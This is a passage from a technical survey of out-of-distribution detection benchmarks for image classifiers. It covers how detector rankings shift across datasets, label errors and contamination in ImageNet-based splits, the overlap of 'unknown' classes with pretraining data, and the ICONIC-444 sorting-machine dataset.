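| 200 ImageNet classes | 34% | 47% | 95% | 84% | 32% |
| 200 bird species | 23% | 2% | 21% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98% | 61% | 22% | 0% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% | 65% | 78% | 39% | 89% |

The Mahalanobis detector separates EuroSAT's satellite images from everyday photographs without error, probably because the two look so different. In FMoW, the known and unknown images are all satellite images, so a detector can't rely on that difference. Noda and colleagues didn't test the Mahalanobis detector on FMoW, but its perfect EuroSAT score is no evidence that it could recognise a new type of building.

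The detectors rank in almost the same order in the two ImageNet rows, but the order differs widely in the others. NegLabel is the best of the seven detectors on ImageNet-1k and the worst on CIFAR-100. Every detector has an FPR95 above 80% on at least one set of known classes. Among detectors that need no extra words or training images, replacing CLIP with other image-text models also changed which one was best on 7 of 13 test sets. Noda and colleagues used one CLIP model to rank detectors on ImageNet-X, so their ranking might not hold for a different model on the same images.

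CLIP-based detectors as a group can also lose their advantage on specialised images. *ICONIC-444* (2026) introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images and tests three CLIP-based detectors on its almond task, chosen for its simplicity. These detectors generally did worse than specialised ones, and CLIP was worse at classifying the known images.

De la Jara and colleagues propose a method to make the choice of detector matter less. It converts a detector's score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among known images and uses the lowest, so an image must look typical on all three to pass. Across five sets of known classes, this reduced the gap in average FPR95 between the best and worst of five detectors from 29.9 points to 3.3. That result is less impressive because they developed the method on smaller versions of the same five tests. But they finalized it before trying it on ImageNet-10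 and ImageNet-20, where it gave a statistically clear improvement for seven of eight detectors. The method is not a safe default for every model. With SigLIP2, a newer image-text model, it made MCM worse on ImageNet-1k, raising FPR95 from 52.1% to 58.5%.

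## Audits of the images, labels and pretraining data

Some apparent detector errors are caused by errors in the test data. Images labelled as unknown can contain objects from known classes, and images of known classes can have the wrong label. Separately, a model that learned the "unknown" classes during pretraining may score differently on them than it would on classes it has never seen.

### Known objects in the unknown sets

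Bitterwolf and colleagues took 400 random images from each commonly used set of unknown images for ImageNet-1k and looked for objects from the 1,000 known classes. Leaving out unclear images, they found such objects in 41.6% of the images from SSB-hard and 53.4% of those from SSB-easy, its companion set of more distant classes.

Some unknown classes overlap with known ones. SSB, for example, includes "rainbow lorikeet" as an unknown class, although "lorikeet" is a known one. In other cases the class is new but an image also shows a known object, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky. Filtering by class name doesn't catch these images. Galil and colleagues had removed broader and narrower versions of the known classes from their ImageNet-21K images, but Bitterwolf and colleagues still found known objects in 38.2% of them.

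When an image labelled out-of-distribution contains a known object, a detector that recognises the object is counted as making a false positive. Suppose that 416 of 1,000 SSB-hard images contain a known object and 584 don't. If detector A accepts 95% of the first group and 10% of the second, it accepts 395 + 58 = 453 images, for an FPR95 of about 45%. Detector B is worse on both groups, accepting 50% of the first and 20% of the second. It accepts 208 + 117 = 325 images, so its FPR95 is about 33%, which looks better than A's.

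The next table shows Rozumnyi and colleagues' results for EVA02-L, a large vision model, on the full sets and on the images left after Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned their samples. Each figure is the best result from 21 detectors, so the detector can differ between figures.

| Set | Images with a known object | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample | Images in cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
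| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 153 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% | 151 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% | 208 |
| Galil and colleagues' set | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% | 212 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% | 288 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 368 |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 383 |

Before cleaning, SSB-easy looked almost as hard as SSB-hard. After cleaning, its FPR95 was less than a third of SSB-hard's, so contamination had hidden most of the effect of distance between classes. The cleaned samples are small, but the standard error on the SSB-hard figure is about three points, much less than the difference between the two benchmarks.

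A detector that rejected every truly unknown image but accepted 95% of those with known objects would have an FPR95 of 39.5% on the full SSB-hard. EVA02-L's FPR95 is lower, at 33.1%. Judging from its 24.0% on the cleaned sample, it seems to accept only about 46% of the images with known objects. Whether it is wrong to reject the other 54% depends on what the detector is for. Bitterwolf and colleagues count a known object even if it is partly hidden or in the background. One of their examples shows a flying fox, which is an unknown class, with oranges, a known class, behind it. Someone sorting photographs by their main subject would want the detector to reject this image.

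### Images with several objects

A split of ImageNet-1k avoids many of the problems with class names, since none of its 1,000 classes is an ancestor of another in WordNet. But images from the unknown classes can still contain objects from the known classes, because ImageNet gives each image only one label and many images show more than one class.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which supply the test images for the ImageNet-protocol, in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). They trained seven annotators, who worked through groups of related classes and drew a box around each object that stood out at first sight. The resulting labels are called ReImageNet.

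| What the new labels show | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One class, matching the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One class, different from the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several classes, none matching the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| None of the 1,000 classes | 1,886 | 3.8% |

By this count, a third of the images show several classes and about 12% have a wrong label. Four earlier studies put the share with several classes between 11.0% and 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues say their rate is higher because they first asked annotators to label every visible object, including tiny ones.

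These rates allow a rough estimate of how many unknown images in a split contain a known object. If each image with several classes has one extra class, drawn at random from the other 999, about 17% of ImageNet-X's unknown images would contain one of its 500 known classes (33.3% × 500/999). The figure would be 5% for P3, which has 151 known classes, and 0.3% for ImageNet-10, which has ten. At the lowest earlier rate, 11.0%, the figure for ImageNet-X would be about 5.5%.

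Some objects, such as computer mice, keyboards and monitors, often appear in the same photograph, so the rate depends on which side of the split each class is on. The ReImageNet labels are public, so anyone could replace these estimates with exact counts for each split.

Extra objects can also make detectors reject images of known classes, especially detectors that use text to represent the unknown. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a bee on a flower. CLIP matched it slightly better to "tickseed sunflower", one of the words for unknown things, than to the known class "bee", so CSP, the detector being tested, rejected it. CSP's word list for unknown things also included "african daisy", although "daisy" is a known class.

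### Class pairs that a split can separate wrongly

Even an image with a single object can have two valid labels. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues identified 151 problematic classes in 48 groups. Some are near-synonyms, some include or form part of another class, and some usually appear together. They also ran OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on the training images of several classes.

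| Classes | Problem | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| laptop, notebook | near-synonyms | OpenCLIP called 44.6% of laptop images "notebook" and 35.8% "laptop" |
| sunglasses, sunglass | same object in the photographs | WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires, but the images show sunglasses |
| tabby, tiger cat, tiger | overlapping names and wrong labels | OpenCLIP called 57.2% of tiger cat images "tabby" and 23.8% "tiger" |
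| African elephant, tusker | one includes the other | an African elephant is also a tusker |
| space bar, computer keyboard | one is part of the other | most keyboards have a space bar |
| sea anemone, anemone fish | usually appear together | a photograph of one often shows both |

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) also describes the two sunglasses classes as an essentially duplicate pair.

P3 makes laptop a known class and notebook an unknown one. A perfect detector would accept about 95% of the notebook images, but notebook is only one of 164 unknown classes, so this adds 0.6 points to FPR95. ImageNet-X probably has more such pairs because it separates classes with the same WordNet parent by design. If 20 of its 500 unknown classes were indistinguishable from known ones, a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of 3.8% and an AUROC of 98%. The best AUROC in the ImageNet-X comparison was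 80.95%, so duplicate classes can't explain most of the errors.

Kisel and colleagues found 29 pairs of identical images with different labels in the validation set. Another 797 validation images, or 1.6%, also appear in the training set under a different label. In a class split, a network could therefore train on a photograph as a known class and then have to reject the same photograph in the test. When Ansari and colleagues paired ImageNet-10 with ImageNet-100, they removed the "race car" class from ImageNet-100 because it shared images with "sports car" in ImageNet-10.

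A class name can also fail to match its pictures, which matters for detectors that use the name. ImageNet-20 has a "canoe" class, but all of its validation images show kayaks. OpenCLIP recognised 48% of these images with the name "canoe" and 100% with "kayak". For the horse class in ImageNet-10, it recognised none of the images with the official name "sorrel" and 98% with "common sorrel horse". The effect on detection could be smaller, because a kayak might still match "canoe" better than any other name in ImageNet-20. But such names could help explain why papers disagree about MCM's score on this set.

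Animal labels can be even worse. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes an audit of 13,450 validation images in 269 classes, mostly wild animals, which found that 12% of the images had wrong labels, with more than 90% wrong in some classes. When Kisel and colleagues had an expert check four members of the weasel family, the labels were right for 68% of the mink images, 44% of the weasel images and 32% of the polecat images. Only one of the 50 "black-footed ferret" images showed that species. Most of the others showed domestic ferrets, which are not an ImageNet-1k class. If a split treats the black-footed ferret as known, a detector that correctly rejects domestic ferrets would get a worse score.

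Such errors are likely because ImageNet's original labellers only confirmed or rejected a suggested label, without seeing the alternatives. When *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) tested other labels in the same way, annotators chose another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the images. Relabelling also produces errors. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier relabelling studies and found that only 33% of the validation images had the same label in every study that had checked them.

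### Fi-ImageNet-1k

Rozumnyi and colleagues built a benchmark, Fi-ImageNet-1k, from some of these errors. It contains the 655 mislabelled validation images they found whose subjects belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One image shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray".

They began with 2,597 images that the ReImageNet annotators hadn't assigned to any class. The annotators had marked 474 of these as "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 as "uncertain". For each image, Rozumnyi and colleagues gathered five kinds of evidence:

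- a description by GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model
- the results of a reverse image search, which could lead to the original photograph
- the original ImageNet label
- the known classes that an image-text model ranked closest to the image
- the known classes that annotators had often confused with the original label

Two annotators then judged each image independently. To call an image unknown, an annotator had to name its real class and find no known object anywhere in it. If the two agreed, their verdict was final. Otherwise a third annotator joined them, and they marked the image as ambiguous and left it out unless all three reached the same verdict.

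| Verdict | Marked "no ImageNet-1k class" | Marked "uncertain" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the 1,000 classes | 205 | 450 | 655 |
| Contains a known class | 197 | 765 | 962 |
| Ambiguous | 72 | 908 | 980 |

The 655 certified images cover 522 classes and make up 1.3% of the validation set, much less than the 3.8% that Volkov and colleagues report as having no valid class. The 1.3% is a safer minimum, because some of the 980 ambiguous images may also be unknown. The second check found a known class in 42% of the images marked "no ImageNet-1k class", which shows how hard it is to rule out 1,000 classes by eye.

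No detector did well. The next table gives the best result for each model. The first three models were trained on ImageNet, and their results are the best of 21 detectors. Results for the other two are the best of seven detectors that use only the known class names.

| Model | Training | Lowest FPR95 | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k labels | 80.2% | 74.2% |
| EVA02-L | unlabelled images, then ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-1k labels | 65.0% | 84.2% |
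| DINOv3-7B | unlabelled images, then a linear classifier on ImageNet-1k | 64.4% | 81.0% |
| CLIP-B/16 | images and captions | 87.0% | 69.1% |
| SigLIP2-g | images and captions | 71.8% | 81.0% |

Adding names for close relatives of the known classes lowered the best FPR95 among the image-text models to 51.3%, and adding the true names of the unknown classes lowered it to 6.0%.

The images are hard partly because many show a close relative of the class in their original label, such as another breed or a similar species. The annotators marked 358 images of this kind as fine-grained. MCM's FPR95, averaged over eight image-text models, was 83.1% on these and 75.6% on the other 297. The second figure is still well above MCM's 60.9% on NINCO, so being a close relative of the labelled class is not the only reason these images are hard. Misleading views and poor image quality may also have fooled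 ImageNet's original checkers.

### Wrong labels on the known side

In a class split, images like those in Fi-ImageNet-1k count as known if their original label is a known class. FPR95 is measured with 5% of known images rejected, and a detector that correctly rejects these images uses up part of that 5%. The threshold must then be lower to accept more of the other known images, which also lets in more unknown images.

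Suppose the scores of known and unknown images form two bell curves of equal width, two standard deviations apart, which gives an FPR95 of 36%. If 1.3% of the images labelled known were actually unknown and the detector gave all of them very low scores, its FPR95 would rise to about 41%. If it rejected only 35% of them, as EVA02-L does, its FPR95 would be about 38%. Mislabelled images therefore raise FPR95 more for a better detector.

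A split adds another source of error. An image can have the label of a known class and really show an unknown one, such as a Great Pyrenees with the label "dalmatian" in ImageNet-X. The ReImageNet counts allow a rough estimate for a split into 500 known and 500 unknown classes:

- 5.5% of images show a single class other than the labelled one. If half of those classes are unknown, that is 2.8%.
- 2.8% show several classes, none of them the labelled one. If each shows two, a quarter would show only unknown classes, or 0.7%.
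- At least 1.3% show nothing from the 1,000 classes.

In total, about 5% of the known test images would really be unknown, or 7% using the higher figure of 3.8% for images with no valid class. The true share could be higher, because Kisel and colleagues found that labels often confuse similar classes, and ImageNet-X splits similar classes between known and unknown.

Once this share passes 5%, even a perfect detector can't have a low FPR95. Suppose 6% of the supposedly known images are mislabelled and look just like the unknown ones. A detector that recognises every image correctly gives high scores only to the other 94%. To accept 95%, it must also accept one in six of the mislabelled images, and so about one in six of the unknown images too. Its FPR95 would be about 17%, but its AUROC would still be 97%, so AUROC is the safer metric for a split like this.

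The altered versions of ImageNet have similar errors. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 images in ImageNet-V2 and 456 of the 30,000 in ImageNet-R have wrong labels. ImageNet-FS-X, the version of ImageNet-X with covariate shift, uses images from both.

### Classes the model saw in pretraining

CLIP's training images came from the internet and almost certainly included wolves, starfish and most other "unknown" classes in these splits. A classifier that starts from a network trained on all of ImageNet-1k has even learned the unknown classes from labelled images.

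Ming and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a class as unknown whenever it isn't on the task's list. This makes sense for many applications, because most objects a system encounters will be things that appear somewhere on the internet.

If a model learned the "unknown" classes during pretraining, a good score doesn't show that the detector can recognise something new, such as a newly discovered species or a product designed after the model was trained. When Cao and colleagues gave CLIP the true names of the unknown classes, it made almost no errors in telling ImageNet-10 from ImageNet-20, which was only possible because it had already learned those classes.

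In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K to raise the best AUROC from 85% to 96%, with CIFAR-100 as known and CIFAR-10 as unknown. CIFAR-10 consists of animals and vehicles, and ImageNet-21K has many classes of both, so the network had probably learned to recognise much of the unknown set during pretraining. It had also learned better features in general, and this result alone doesn't show which mattered more.

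Familiarity can also make detection harder. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) froze the features of networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k and trained only a linear classifier on the known classes. The familiar unknown images were new photographs, but they came from 30 ImageNet classes that the networks had seen in pretraining. The table gives AUROCs for the softmax baseline with a ResNet-50.

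| Pretraining method | Labels used | CIFAR-10 known, CIFAR-100 unknown | CIFAR-10 known, familiar ImageNet classes unknown | CIFAR-100 known, familiar ImageNet classes unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | yes | 88.3% | 95.8% | 80.0% |
| BYOL | no | 86.6% | 86.0% | 72.5% |
| SwAV | no | 85.0% | 81.1% | 71.7% |
| MoCo v2 | no | 84.8% | 69.4% | 49.2% |

All four networks classified the known images about equally well, at 90% to 92% for CIFAR-10, but they differed greatly in rejecting familiar unknown classes. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how each network arranges its features. Supervised pretraining packs the images of each class tightly together, so a familiar unknown class tends to stay in its own region, away from the known ones. Pretraining without labels scatters the images more widely, and some land where the linear classifier is confident about a known class. They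 report that CLIP shares this weakness. Measuring distances between features instead of using the linear classifier avoided the problem.

The comparison between pretraining methods is fairly convincing because all of them were tested on the same images. The comparison between unfamiliar and familiar classes is weaker, since the ImageNet photographs are much sharper than the tiny CIFAR images, which could make them easier or harder. MCM doesn't train a linear classifier, so the result applies to it only indirectly.

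Palechor and colleagues trained their networks from scratch for P1, P2 and P3, so the training data included none of the unknown classes. CLIP-based detectors score much higher on P3, but this may be partly because CLIP's pretraining data included P3's unknown classes.

### ICONIC-444, a dataset from a sorting machine

*ICONIC-444* raises the same objection to ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21K, a common source of pretraining data. The paper's own dataset has 3.1 million images of small objects such as grains, nuts, pasta and broken glass, in 444 classes, 387 of which are food.

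The images come from an industrial sorting machine that photographs objects in free fall against a blue background. The team ran one class through the machine at a time, cleaned it between runs and photographed each object only once, so the labels come from what they put into the machine rather than from someone's judgement of a picture. Automatic and manual checks removed dust and objects that touched one another. These steps largely avoid the mixed images, overlapping classes and duplicates found in ImageNet.

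The benchmark has four tasks, whose known classes are 7 classes of almond product, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seed and kernel, and 324 kinds of food, respectively. Near-OOD images show other food, and far-OOD images show non-food objects. All come from the same machine, so these tests are class splits too. An "extreme" group adds photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places and Textures. The table gives FPR95 for five of the 22 detectors, averaged over the four tasks and two kinds of network.

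| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7% | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 43.8% | 33.6% | 18.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 48.2% | 36.9% | 20.4% |
| Energy | 59.8% | 48.6% | 55.5% |
| Softmax baseline | 68.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% |

GRAM, which checks how features within the network's layers vary together, was the best detector in every group, but on the almond task it still accepted 93.4% of rye flakes and 90.6% of wood pellets. The softmax baseline accepted more than half of the ordinary photographs, although they look nothing like grains or nuts.

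Nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis beat the softmax baseline on ICONIC-444 but did much worse than it on ImageNet-OOD. *ICONIC-444* suggests that its uniform images produce more regular features, which suits detectors that measure distances between features. A ranking on this dataset may therefore not apply to everyday photographs.

The clean labels also allow a stricter measure, FPR99, which sets the threshold so that 99% of known images pass, because a food company can't afford to throw away 5% of its good products. GRAM's near-OOD error rises from 35.7% to 54.6% on this measure. FPR99 would mean little on ImageNet, where far more than 1% of the labels are wrong.

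*ICONIC-444* reduces pretraining exposure but doesn't eliminate it. CLIP's training data surely includes images of almonds and wheat, though probably not photographs from the machine used for this dataset. CLIP is less likely to have learned to distinguish 12 varieties of wheat. Since the dataset is public, future models may train on it.
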